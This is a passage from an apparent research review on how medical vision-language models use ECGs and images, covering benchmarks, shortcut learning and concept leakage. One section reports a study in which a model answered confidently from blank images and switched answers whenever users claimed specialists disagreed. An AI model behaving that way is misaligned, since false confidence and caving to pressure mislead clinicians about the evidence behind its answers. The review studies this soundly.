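| Gemini-3-Flash | Initial | 63.72% | 55.12% | 55.54% |
| GEM | Guided | 67.28% | 30.51% | 31.26% |
| ECG-R1-RL | Guided | 22.60% | 15.82% | 17.06% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Guided | 91.96% | 93.29% | 91.60% |

### The first answer comes from the recording

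Without the right ECG, initial accuracy falls to between 50% and 56% on PTB-XL and to about 51% on MIMIC-IV-ECG. So all three models use the recording for their first answer, and the two specialists depend on it heavily. The correct ECG raises accuracy by about 36 percentage points for ECG-R1-RL and 29 for GEM, but only 9 for Gemini-3-Flash.

Without an ECG, GEM scores 55.35% and 50.73% on the two archives, exactly what a model would score by always answering No. GEM almost certainly gave that answer every time.

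A model can score low with an unrelated ECG even if it reads every tracing perfectly. Suppose the question is whether the patient has left bundle branch block. The unrelated ECG usually won't show the block, so the model will say No, which is marked wrong if the original patient had the block and right if not. This again gives about 55% on PTB-XL. GEM and ECG-R1-RL score close to that, as expected if they are reading whatever tracing they get.

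The controls don't show which part of the recording the models use, or whether it is a medically valid sign.

### The guided answer depends on the model

Gemini-3-Flash answers the guided question about as well with no ECG or the wrong ECG as with the right one. For this model, the question therefore tests whether it can apply textbook rules to findings stated in the prompt, which takes some medical knowledge but no ability to interpret a tracing. The same is probably true of Hulu-Med 32B, whose guided accuracy is almost perfect, though Oh and colleagues didn't run the controls on it.

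GEM, by contrast, needed the recording for most of its correct answers to the guided question. It had the highest guided accuracy of the four specialists, but when the researchers removed the ECG and kept the supplied reasoning, its accuracy fell by 37 points, to slightly below random guessing. Its high guided accuracy is therefore not clear evidence that it could use the supplied reasoning.

GEM's low scores could come partly from caution, because the third option lets a model ask for further findings. That reply scores zero, but it is defensible when there is no image, since the system prompt tells the models to choose answers that match what is visible in the ECG image. An unrelated ECG gives a similar reason to ask, because it conflicts with the findings in the prompt. ECG-R1-RL's results are even harder to interpret, because its guided accuracy was already so low that it had little room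 to fall.

The controls kept the third option, so they don't explain ECG-R1-RL's 90% accuracy on the Yes-or-No version. An easy test would be to run that version without the ECG. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the model would have to be using the supplied findings. If it dropped to about 50%, that would mean the model had been repeating its initial reading of the tracing.

Even without that test, the controls show that initial and guided accuracy measure different things. Initial accuracy measures how well a model diagnoses from a recording, but what guided accuracy measures varies from model to model. Gemini-3-Flash's rise from 64% to 92% doesn't mean it has become better at reading ECGs, because it gets the second score without being given one. Nor does ECG-R1-RL's fall from 86% to 23% mean it has lost 63 points of diagnostic skill.

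### The same controls in the emergency department

General models can ignore an ECG altogether when the prompt contains other useful information. In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) gave four general models the records of about 6,000 emergency visits. Each record included the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results as text, and their first ECG as an image. The models had to predict admission to intensive care and, separately, serious deterioration such as cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The researchers then repeated the test with another patient's ECG and again with no ECG.

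Giving the models the right ECG did not consistently improve their accuracy. When predicting intensive care admission, all four models did slightly worse with the patient's own ECG than with another patient's. Qwen3.5-4B had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the outcome) of 52.3% with the right ECG, 52.5% with the wrong one and 53.4% with none. MedGemma 1.5 did better with an ECG than without one, but the wrong ECG helped it just as much as the right one. If Liang and colleagues had only compared results with and without an ECG, they would have concluded that MedGemma was reading it.

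Ordinary fine-tuning made the predictions much better without making them depend on the ECG. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy reached 74.7% with the right ECG, 73.8% with the wrong one and 74.7% with none. The researchers also tried a method that rewards the model for giving the correct answer a higher probability when the right ECG is attached. With this method, accuracy was 16.5 points higher with the right ECG than with the wrong one, but accuracy with the right ECG was 70.6%, lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

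When a model has a full set of hospital records, an ECG may add little, so ignoring it isn't always a serious mistake. The benchmark's opening question is different because the recording is the only useful information it contains. GEM stands out because it still depended on the recording when the prompt also contained the whole answer.

### Two physicians on the same cases

The two physicians who took the exam worked through one case for each diagnostic route, 73 from PTB-XL and 74 from MIMIC-IV-ECG. Oh and colleagues gave three models the identical cases:

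| | PTB-XL initial | PTB-XL completion | PTB-XL guided | MIMIC-IV-ECG initial | MIMIC-IV-ECG completion | MIMIC-IV-ECG guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 79.45% | 2.74% | 53.42% | 75.68% | 4.05% | 48.65% |
| ECG-R1-RL | 84.93% | 8.22% | 21.92% | 74.32% | 6.76% | 22.97% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.12% | 6.85% | 94.52% | 60.81% | 6.76% | 95.95% |
| Physician A | 86.30% | 56.16% | 72.60% | 81.08% | 51.35% | 89.19% |
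| Physician B | 86.30% | 71.23% | 89.04% | 81.08% | 75.68% | 93.24% |

(Completion is the hard version.)

On the opening question for PTB-XL, ECG-R1-RL got 62 of 73 cases right, compared with 63 for the physicians. It then completed 6 chains, while the two physicians completed 41 and 52. The samples are small, but the gap is far larger than sampling error would explain. Neither physician was a cardiologist, so a cardiologist might do better still.

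Gemini-3-Flash had higher guided accuracy than both physicians on both archives but completed about as few chains as ECG-R1-RL, so high guided accuracy doesn't mean a model is good at reading ECGs.

The accuracy on each type of question, again for PTB-XL, shows where the models fall behind:

| Step | GEM | ECG-R1-RL | Gemini-3-Flash | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the criterion | 60.4% | 85.2% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
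| Judging whether the finding is present | 63.7% | 73.1% | 61.0% | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| Naming the leads | 48.8% | 53.7% | 68.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Picking the time segment | 27.5% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Picking the range of values | 26.2% | 29.9% | 36.4% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Deciding on the diagnosis | 33.0% | 35.7% | 67.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

Gemini-3-Flash nearly matches the physicians at choosing the criterion, but drops to 61% on whether the finding is present, where guessing would get about 50%. ECG-R1-RL is better at judging presence but only half as good at saying where in the recording the finding appears. This combination is strange for a model that has found a wide QRS complex. The model may recognise left bundle branch block from the whole tracing and then say yes to each textbook finding without looking for it. Or it may see the complex but be unable to handle questions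 about time segments, which its training didn't cover.

ECG-R1-RL did no better in the free-form version of the exam, where it wrote out its own times and measurements. The other two models also completed few chains on PTB-XL (6.32% for Gemini-3-Flash and 4.22% for GEM), and Gemini-3-Flash's soft completion fell from 11.28% to 7.43%. These results don't rule out the second explanation, because a model that has never learned to express a location will do poorly whether it chooses one or writes one.

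### What depth can and can't show

Without the right ECG, the models kept 72% to 91% of their depth, the 0-to-4 score for how far a model gets with each finding. Oh and colleagues also infer from this that the models use the ECG only for a global impression, and that the correct image helps little once the exam demands precise localisation.

The trouble is that a model can earn much of this score blind. Choosing the criterion is worth one point and takes textbook knowledge. Judging whether the finding is present is worth another, and a coin toss gets it half the time. If a model chooses the right criterion with probability k, its expected depth from these two steps alone is

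k + k × ½

A model with perfect textbook knowledge therefore averages 1.5 without seeing anything. Applying the formula to the 73 PTB-XL cases, and allowing nothing for lucky guesses on the later steps, gives:

| | Depth with the correct ECG | Depth from criteria and coin tosses | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 1.15 | 0.91 | 79% |
| ECG-R1-RL | 1.68 | 1.28 | 76% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.86 | 1.44 | 78% |
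| Physician A | 3.47 | 1.50 | 43% |
| Physician B | 3.73 | 1.50 | 40% |

A model that could no longer detect or locate any findings would still keep more than three quarters of its depth. The 72% to 91% that Oh and colleagues report is about what such a model should produce. We can't conclude from it that the models fail at localisation in particular, because they could be just as bad at detecting whether a finding is present.

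Depth does support a broader version of the conclusion. Having the correct ECG rather than none adds only about 0.2 to 0.3 points for these models, whereas it would add around two for the physicians. The specialist models therefore use very little of the recording in their individual steps, however much they use it for their first answer.

Gemini-3-Flash scored 1.88 on PTB-XL with no ECG, well above the 1.44 in the table, so it must have used clues in the exam's text. For example, once a model has established that the QRS complex is prolonged, it can rule out any range of values below 120 ms.

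Completing a chain also does not always show that a model read the patient's ECG. Oh and colleagues stress that ECG-R1-RL's completion on PTB-XL falls from 6.42% to 0.39% without an ECG. But with an unrelated ECG it is 3.44%, and Gemini-3-Flash completes 5.35% of chains with an unrelated ECG, against 6.84% with the right one. Many of the chains completed with an unrelated ECG are probably negative cases, where that ECG also happens to lack the finding.

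### A study that found the opposite weakness

Oh and colleagues conclude that current models know the medicine but can't find the evidence. Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, seem to find the reverse for models built to process signals directly, such as OpenTSLM. They report good perception and a lack of medical knowledge. (Some of them also helped to build OpenTSLM.)

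Their method, ECG_ReasonEval, grades the explanation a model writes with its diagnosis. To grade perception, Claude Opus 4.5 splits the explanation into separate findings, such as "irregular RR intervals" (uneven gaps between beats), then writes and runs code that checks each one against the raw signal. On 1,000 reports written by cardiologists, split between tuning and testing, the checker confirmed 83% of the findings and every finding in 67% of the reports. When the researchers replaced terms with their opposites, such as "wide" with "narrow", it confirmed every finding in only 12% of the reports.

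To score deduction, software removes the diagnosis from the explanation and searches a database of diagnostic criteria for the closest matches. The score is the share of those matches that belong to the patient's true diagnosis. When the software searched with criteria written by three physicians, the top match belonged to the right diagnosis about 80% of the time.

On questions about the shape of the waves, the checker fully confirmed 30% of OpenTSLM's explanations, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6% for Claude Opus 4.5 working from a plot. But OpenTSLM's top match was right 14% of the time, against 28% for Gemini. In one example, OpenTSLM correctly described inverted T waves but failed to connect them with thickening of the left ventricle. Claude correctly diagnosed an infarction but cited deep QS complexes (QRS complexes with no upward part) that weren't on the tracing.

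"Good perception" is a generous description of OpenTSLM's results. Its 30% was its best result, and on the other three tasks the figure was between 7% and 9%. Gemini, the general model, was more accurate when individual findings were counted instead of whole explanations. The checker confirmed 63% to 67% of Gemini's findings and 52% to 62% of OpenTSLM's, depending on the task.

The two studies also use different tests for abilities that sound the same. ECG_ReasonEval scores perception only on the findings a model mentions, so a model can do well by reporting easy observations and leaving out the one that decides the diagnosis. The benchmark names the decisive finding and requires the model to locate it. For medical knowledge, the benchmark gives the diagnosis and requires the model to pick the criterion to evaluate from a list that includes the right answer. ECG_ReasonEval goes from a description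 to a diagnosis, with dozens of possibilities on some tasks, which is much harder.

The deduction score in ECG_ReasonEval is also hard to separate from accuracy. Suppose a model misreads a narrow QRS complex as wide and reasons correctly from that to left bundle branch block. The search will retrieve criteria for left bundle branch block, which the patient doesn't have, so the model gets a low deduction score even though its only mistake was in perception. Across models and tasks, the deduction score had a correlation of 0.70 with the accuracy of the final answer, compared with 0.18 for the perception score. Xu and colleagues suggest that accurate models may be memorising pairs of text and diagnosis. Their scoring method could produce much of the same pattern, because a model that gives the wrong diagnosis will usually describe the wrong disease too.

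Most of the disagreement between the studies disappears when similar models are compared. OpenTSLM, the only model in both studies, did badly on medical knowledge in each. In the first version of the benchmark paper, its average depth on PTB-XL was 0.17, below the 0.32 for random answers, so it must usually have failed at the first step, choosing the criterion. In both studies, large general models knew the criteria fairly well but often described findings that weren't there. Different models have different weaknesses, and neither study supports a single diagnosis for all of them.

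### Answers to blank images

*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's responses would show a user that it was answering without evidence, either because they include an admission or because the model backs down when challenged. The study used 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, each with a medical image such as an ECG, an X-ray or a skin photograph. The researchers sometimes replaced the image with a blank white one of the same size.

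In ten attempts at each of the 60 questions, a leading general model got 38 right every time, with or without the real image. It needed the image for only 4, and it got the rest wrong either way or answered them inconsistently. The written case descriptions evidently revealed most of the answers, much as the supplied reasoning does for Gemini-3-Flash on the guided question.

The model's responses to 35 of the 60 questions mentioned the blank image, but 29 of those still gave a confident answer, although the instructions explicitly allowed the model to decline. ECG-R1-RL apparently makes the reverse mistake on the guided question. In both cases, the model's stated need for evidence does not reliably indicate whether it has any.

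Challenging the model didn't help either. When Felizzi and colleagues asked whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% of the answers it had given with the real image and 51.8% of those it had given with a blank. When they claimed that three specialists agreed on a different answer, it changed 94.4% and 98.1%, always to the invented specialists' answer. It changed its answers to all four questions that needed the image at the first challenge, even though it still had the image. The sample is small and most of the results come from one model, but they don't support the idea that a model is less likely to change an answer when it has seen the evidence.

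This makes high guided accuracy look less reassuring. With an unrelated ECG attached, Gemini-3-Flash still gave the answer the supplied steps called for in 91.60% of cases, and the benchmark counted it as correct, even though the tracing contradicted many of those steps. A doctor who had opened the wrong patient's ECG, or typed in the wrong QRS duration, would want the model to flag the mismatch.

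## Is the learned pattern a valid sign or an accident of the data?

The guided question changes the text given to the model but not the recording. ECG-R1 might recognise left bundle branch block from the shape of the heartbeats, or from electrical noise that one ward's machine adds to its recordings. Both are still in the recording when Oh and colleagues supply the correct findings. Whichever one the model relies on, its final answer depends on what it does with the added text, so the collapse isn't evidence for a shortcut over a valid sign. Withholding the ECG doesn't distinguish them either, because it removes both the noise and the heartbeats.

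A shortcut is a feature that stops predicting the label when conditions change, so to show that a model relies on one, researchers have to change the conditions or the feature itself. They have done both with X-rays.

### Pneumonia at a third hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested it on new X-rays from both systems and from a third, in Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

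| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 looks like a loss of skill at an unfamiliar hospital. But within either training hospital the model did no better than in Indiana, so the figure that needs explaining is the 0.931. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model could rank patients fairly well by hospital alone. If s is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and h is the share of all other X-rays that do, a rule that only looks at the hospital has

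AUC = (1 + s − h) / 2

Here s is about 0.91 and h is about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set. A network could also identify which of the two hospitals an image came from, with more than 99.9% accuracy.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the model's score rose at the training hospitals, but the gain didn't carry over to Indiana. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original fall in AUC, because the researchers changed the link between hospital and disease and held the rest constant.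 The experiment doesn't show which part of the image revealed the hospital. The Indiana results are also imprecise, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

A model that can detect a cue doesn't necessarily use it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, cite evidence that clinical models often encode a patient's age or sex without basing unfair predictions on it. Whether a model uses such a cue depends partly on the training data. Jabbour (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, reports that networks could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray with an AUC of 0.96, and tended to use sex as a shortcut when it was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. Müller and Berens also found that reliance on a shortcut depended on the strength of this kind of correlation.

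Researchers can look for this kind of reliance without data from a new hospital. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) used breast X-rays from the US and the UK. About 3% of the US examinations showed cancer, compared with about 34% of the UK ones, so the country was a possible shortcut. The scanner model and the markers that label each view were others. One of their checks compares a model's accuracy when the suspected cue agrees with the diagnosis and when it conflicts. A model that relies on the cue will do much worse on the conflicting cases.

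COVID-19 detectors are another well-known example. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of misleading clues in medical exam questions, cites a 2021 paper by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee whose title is its conclusion, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. But a COVID-19 model can also lose accuracy within a single hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a model had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran until January 2022. The patients, their treatment and the virus all changed over that period, and any of these changes could lower accuracy without a shortcut.

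### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Editing an image can change one feature while keeping the patient, the hospital and the machine the same. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built software that adds a chosen disease to an existing chest X-ray. They took X-rays with no reported abnormality, made six versions of each with a different condition added, and compared four existing models' predictions on the original and edited images.

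If a model recognises a hernia by seeing the hernia, adding fluid to the lungs shouldn't make it predict one. Yet in all four models, adding one condition changed the predictions for all the others. Even Ark+, the least affected, ranked every other finding as more likely after the researchers added a lung mass, with percentile increases of 20% to 58%. Cooke and colleagues suggest that the models had learned that sick people tend to have several conditions at once, so that any sign of illness counted towards every diagnosis.

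The edits often changed more than the test allows. Two radiology readers checked 800 edited X-rays and found an unrequested enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added lung fluid and in 35% to 50% of those with other added conditions. A model that gave these images a higher score for an enlarged heart was therefore often correct. The editing software had learned from real hospital X-rays, in which diseases occur together, so it could reproduce the association that the test was meant to break. The comparison also lacks a neutral edit, so some of the change in score could be a reaction to the editing itself.

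Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays. It relied less on unrelated findings, and its AUC improved for most conditions. But each edited image contained only one intended disease, so the new model learned a coincidence opposite to the original one and tended to miss a finding when another was present.

### Erasing the evidence

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, started from the other end and removed the sign that should decide the answer. The study used 219 medical images with a marked lesion, including polyps, breast masses and brain tumours. Software erased each lesion and filled the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, it erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. The models then had to say whether the lesion was there. The main score is

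evidence sensitivity = share of "absent" or "refer" answers after erasing the lesion − share of the same answers after the control edit

A model that ignores the image scores zero, and so does one that says "absent" whenever it notices an edit.

Nine leading general models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, answered 83% to 89% of questions correctly when the lesion was intact. When the lesion was gone, they still reported it in 41% to 62% of cases. Their evidence sensitivity ranged from 0.27 to 0.47.

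Gurram concludes that such models often answer from the question rather than the image, but the study's other results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The same models reported a lesion in just 9% to 31% of unedited images without one, and each model's rate was about 25 to 34 percentage points lower than on the erased images. If the question alone had produced the false reports, the two rates should have been similar. Something that remained in the erased images probably contributed, such as swelling around a tumour or a rim that the eraser missed.

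Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images had been edited, reported a finding in 55% of their readings of erased images. Summing the published counts shows that they also did so in 23 of 64 readings (36%) of unedited images without a lesion, so they were inclined to see abnormalities anyway. Their readings supported the claim that the lesions had been removed only for colonoscopy, where they checked six erased images. The nine models together still reported 45% of the erased polyps in colonoscopy.

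When Gurram trained a small model on images with erased lesions but no control edits, it learned to treat editing as a sign that no lesion was present. After an unfamiliar tool edited a different part of the image, the model missed 43% of the lesions that were still visible. Adding control edits to the training data reduced this to 16–23%.

### Removing clues from the questions

A shortcut can also be in the wording of a question. Wang and colleagues examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions with medical images from six collections. Open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

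The researchers rank the evidence that a particular clue is a shortcut in four steps:

1. A rule or a model flags the clue as suspicious.
2. Models can still answer when they receive only part of the question, such as the options without the image.
3. Accuracy changes when someone removes the clue and keeps the medical content and the correct answer.
4. Experts confirm that the edited question is medically valid and that the edit has weakened the clue.

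The third step was to edit 306 questions in which the correct option was conspicuously longer than the others. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the reworded wrong options more often and the untouched wrong options less often, which suggests that the length clue had mattered and the questions hadn't simply become harder. Removing giveaway words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

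Most suspected shortcuts are not confirmed. Wang and colleagues screened 1,347 cases for tubes, implants and other devices that might reveal the diagnosis, and confirmed only nine as likely shortcuts. Some models often mentioned an arrow or a circle on the image but lost little accuracy when the researchers erased it.

This work produced MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions on which models score 5.2% without the image and only 26.6% with the full question. The 5.2% score is far below the 20% that guessing would give on at least one of the three source collections. It probably reflects both the removal of clues and the researchers' selection of questions that seemed to depend on the image.

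### Which shortcuts could explain the ECG scores?

The collapse doesn't reach even the first step on this scale, because it doesn't point to a particular cue. The benchmark's design does rule out some cues. Oh and colleagues drew all the ECG images from the raw voltages with the same program, so a hospital's typeface or a mark in the corner can't explain the scores. A shortcut like the one in the pneumonia study wouldn't help much either. Oh and colleagues report each archive separately, and each is roughly balanced between positive and negative cases, so recognising the archive reveals little about the answer.

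A model could still use cues that vary within an archive. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, name recording-device artefacts and local labelling habits as possible shortcuts for ECG models, although they don't show that a model used either. Age, sex and other diseases could also be shortcuts. Oh and colleagues excluded noisy recordings and some complicated cases with several conditions, which should make noise and coexisting disease less useful as cues.

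A single cue would also have to be very strong. If positive and negative cases are equal in number, and the cue appears in a share s of positives and h of negatives, a model relying on it alone would have an accuracy of (1 + s − h) / 2. Reaching ECG-R1-RL's 85.86% on PTB-XL would therefore require a gap of about 72 percentage points between s and h, such as 86% of positives and 14% of negatives. One ward's machine is unlikely to match 17 different diagnoses that closely. The model could have learned several cues, or used weaker ones alongside valid signs.

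The most plausible cue that could serve for every diagnosis is a general impression that the tracing is abnormal, much like the one Cooke and colleagues found in X-ray models. The control with an unrelated ECG gives rough evidence against the crudest version of this shortcut, in which the model says Yes to any abnormal tracing. If Yes answers were spread evenly over positive and negative cases, ECG-R1-RL's 54.15% in that control would mean that it said Yes about 11% of the time, or at most about 28% allowing for sampling error. A model using the crude shortcut should have said Yes more often, since nearly half of the benchmark's PTB-XL cases are positive for some diagnosis.

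A separate problem is that ECG-R1 was trained on material from the same two archives. If some of the benchmark's recordings were in the training data, the model might have memorised their diagnoses. But to reach 85.86% that way while guessing on the rest, it would need to have memorised about 72% of the benchmark's diagnoses. That seems unlikely, since Jin and colleagues describe a single pass through the data for the main stage of training. Familiarity with the archives' machines, patients and labelling habits is more likely to have inflated the score, and a test on the same archives can't measure that effect. Such familiarity isn't enough by itself to produce a high score, since OpenTSLM had some too and still scored close to guessing.

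### LuminaECG in Brazil, China and Germany

Gao and colleagues did test an ECG language model, LuminaECG, elsewhere. They trained the small Qwen-based model on about 720,000 recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG. Software coloured the P waves green, the QRS complexes red and the T waves blue on each image. GPT-4o wrote a report for each image from the ECG machine's diagnosis and the measured values, and was instructed to add nothing that these did not support.

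The researchers then tested the model on recordings from three other countries without further training. For comparison, they trained a conventional network on the same MIMIC-IV-ECG waveforms, and they describe the two as matched on that archive. The scores are F1 from 0 to 1, averaged over six diagnoses:

| Test recordings | LuminaECG | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil (827) | 0.840 | 0.470 |
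| China (45,151) | 0.644 | 0.350 |
| Germany, PTB-XL (4,396) | 0.678 | 0.049 |

Gao and colleagues set out to test whether LuminaECG relies on the waves or on correlated shortcuts, and they take these results as a sign that it depends less on shortcuts. The results show that much of what it learned is useful in other countries. But they never changed a suspected cue, so they are inferring the explanation from the scores.

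The two models also differ in more than their training. The recordings from the other countries had coloured waves too, so software had already done part of the reading for LuminaECG at every hospital, whereas the conventional network had to find the waves itself. The conventional network's score of 0.049 in Germany is so low that a technical mismatch, such as a difference in how the archives scale voltages, is worth ruling out before blaming a shortcut.

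LuminaECG's F1 score varied more between countries for some diagnoses than for others. For atrial fibrillation, it was about 0.9 in both China and Germany, but for left bundle branch block it was 0.929 in Brazil and 0.315 in China. For first-degree AV block, which is diagnosed from one measurement, it was 0.818 in Brazil and 0.430 in Germany.

Gao and colleagues also tested ECG-R1, but only on MIMIC-IV-ECG, and report that it recovered 1.1% of urgent findings. Oh and colleagues measured its initial accuracy at 80.41% on recordings from the same archive. The two tests cover different diagnoses, but the answer format probably explains much of the gap. Gao and colleagues compared free-text reports with Chinese references in eight fixed sections, whereas ECG-R1 had learned a different format. The 1.1% is therefore poor evidence of what ECG-R1 can recognise, and it does not measure how the model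 would perform at another hospital.

### A shortcut or an ordinary change?

LuminaECG's uneven scores could arise even if it read tracings equally well in every country, because F1 depends on how common a condition is. A model that detects 90% of patients with a condition and correctly clears 98% of the others has an F1 of about 0.87 where 10% of patients have the condition. Where only 1% have it, the F1 falls to about 0.46 because false alarms outnumber correct detections. Hospitals may also label borderline tracings differently, which could affect the scores too.

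A lack of training examples can have an even larger effect. Gurram's own model, MedScope-4B, reported only 9.6% of erased lesions, far fewer than the leading general models. On a new collection of chest X-rays, it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung. Gurram traced this mainly to the early training data, which included only four images of the condition, though the result alone might well have suggested a shortcut. A version trained with more such patients found 53 of 100 new cases.

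Changing the cue can separate these explanations, and ECGs should be easier to edit than X-rays for at least some diagnoses. A researcher could take a slow, normal tracing with a PR interval of 160 ms and move every P wave 80 ms earlier. The interval would then be 240 ms, which meets the criterion for first-degree AV block. As a control, the same software could move the P waves by only 20 ms, which keeps the interval normal. If the researcher also suspected that the model relied on one machine's noise, they could add that noise to other tracings without touching the waves. The combined results would show what the model was using:

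| | Answer changes with the PR interval | Answer doesn't change with the PR interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer doesn't change with the noise** | Valid sign | Some other feature |
| **Answer changes with the noise** | Both | Shortcut |

Editing a suspected cue in a recording leaves the patient, equipment and label the same, so none of them can explain a changed answer. But the researcher has to suspect the right cue in advance, and some cues would be hard to edit. Left bundle branch block, for example, would require changing much of the ECG tracing. Testing at a new hospital changes many cues at once, including some that nobody has thought of, so it can expose a weakness that the edits missed, but further edits would be needed to find its cause.

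## Does failing to use correct steps show that the knowledge is missing?

Editing a recording can show what a model's first diagnosis depends on, but not why correct steps make its second one worse. The model may understand the steps and still do worse when given them. Other researchers have also given medical models correct intermediate information, and in one study it lowered the scores of models that clearly knew the subject.

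### Supplying findings, or the right part of an image

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) tests how models work through difficult cases in neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and spine. A model starts with the patient's history, requests up to six scans one at a time, and updates a list of four possible diagnoses as it goes. Another language model scores the final diagnosis from 0 to 1 against a rubric that physicians have checked. To find out where the models fail, the researchers varied the evidence and averaged the scores of several models:

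| Evidence | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|
| History only | 0.26 |
| Scans the model requests | 0.39 |
| All scans at once | 0.42 |
| Scans in the physicians' preferred order | 0.44 |
| Requested scans plus experts' written findings | 0.58 |

The written findings raised the score by 0.19, about four times the gain from showing the scans in the preferred order. The models could evidently use many findings they had failed to see themselves. They received the experts' text along with the scans, so the result doesn't show whether they still used the images. The cases come from a published teaching collection, and whoever wrote the findings probably knew the diagnosis and may have worded them to fit it. Even with this help, the models scored only 0.58, so failing to see the findings wasn't their only problem.

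*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that models often answered questions about medical images less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly, and that giving them expert-level descriptions of the image reduced this loss of accuracy.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, supplied the correct location instead of a description. They used radiology images on which annotators had marked the organs with boxes, cropped each image to the relevant box, and had the models answer from the crop alone. On a set of 589 questions about anatomy, all four models became less accurate at the questions with yes-or-no or one-word answers:

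| Model | Full image | Correct region only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% |

GPT-5.5 had answered most of these questions correctly from the full image, so its 18-point fall isn't evidence of missing knowledge. Chen and colleagues think that cropping removed context, such as the surrounding anatomy that shows which side of the body is in view, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this. Cropped images may also look unlike anything in the models' training. Random crops of the same size, or gradually wider crops around the correct box, would help separate the two causes.

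Lost context can't explain ECG-R1's collapse, because the benchmark keeps the whole recording attached. But in both tests the help changed the task as well as adding information, and either change could have lowered the score.

### Why a true correction can lower accuracy

Researchers have studied harmful corrections most closely in concept bottleneck models. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that these models have two parts. The first scores the input on several named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings. The second uses those scores to predict a label, such as the bird's species. A user can replace a wrong score with the true value, and the second part then recalculates the label. In a medical version, the concepts could be findings such as a wide QRS complex.

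Correcting a model's concept scores often improves its predictions. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes models trained to limit how much extra information the scores can hold, and their accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more concepts. In other models, corrections make the predictions worse. The usual explanation is leakage, meaning that a score contains information beyond the concept it is named after.

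Suppose a model has to tell disease A from disease B. Half the patients have each disease, and the model's only concept is a finding that is present in both. The true score is 1.0 for everyone, which gives no clue to the disease. But if both parts learn together, the first can reduce the training penalty by scoring the finding as 0.6 in patients with A and 0.7 in patients with B. Anyone who counts scores above 0.5 as "present" will think the model recognises the finding perfectly. The second part learns that anything above 0.65 means B, and the model gets every diagnosis right. A user then replaces each score with the true value:

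| True disease | Model's score | Diagnosis | Corrected score | Diagnosis after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | A (right) | 1.0 | B (wrong) |
| B | 0.7 | B (right) | 1.0 | B (right) |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every correction was true. The first part can still distinguish the diseases, but it passed on the difference through decimals that the correction erased.

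*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows the effect on artificial data in which the true concepts reveal nothing about the label. Models that used graded scores still reached high accuracy. When the researchers forced the scores to be 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage by how far a model exceeds the best accuracy that the true concepts allow:

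leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

In the example, this is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses a different measure. It takes the accuracy of the second part when trained separately on the true concepts, and subtracts the original model's accuracy after all its concepts have been corrected. In the example, both figures are 50%, so the result is zero despite the leakage. This fits the paper's conclusion that poor accuracy after correction always indicates leakage, but good accuracy doesn't rule it out.

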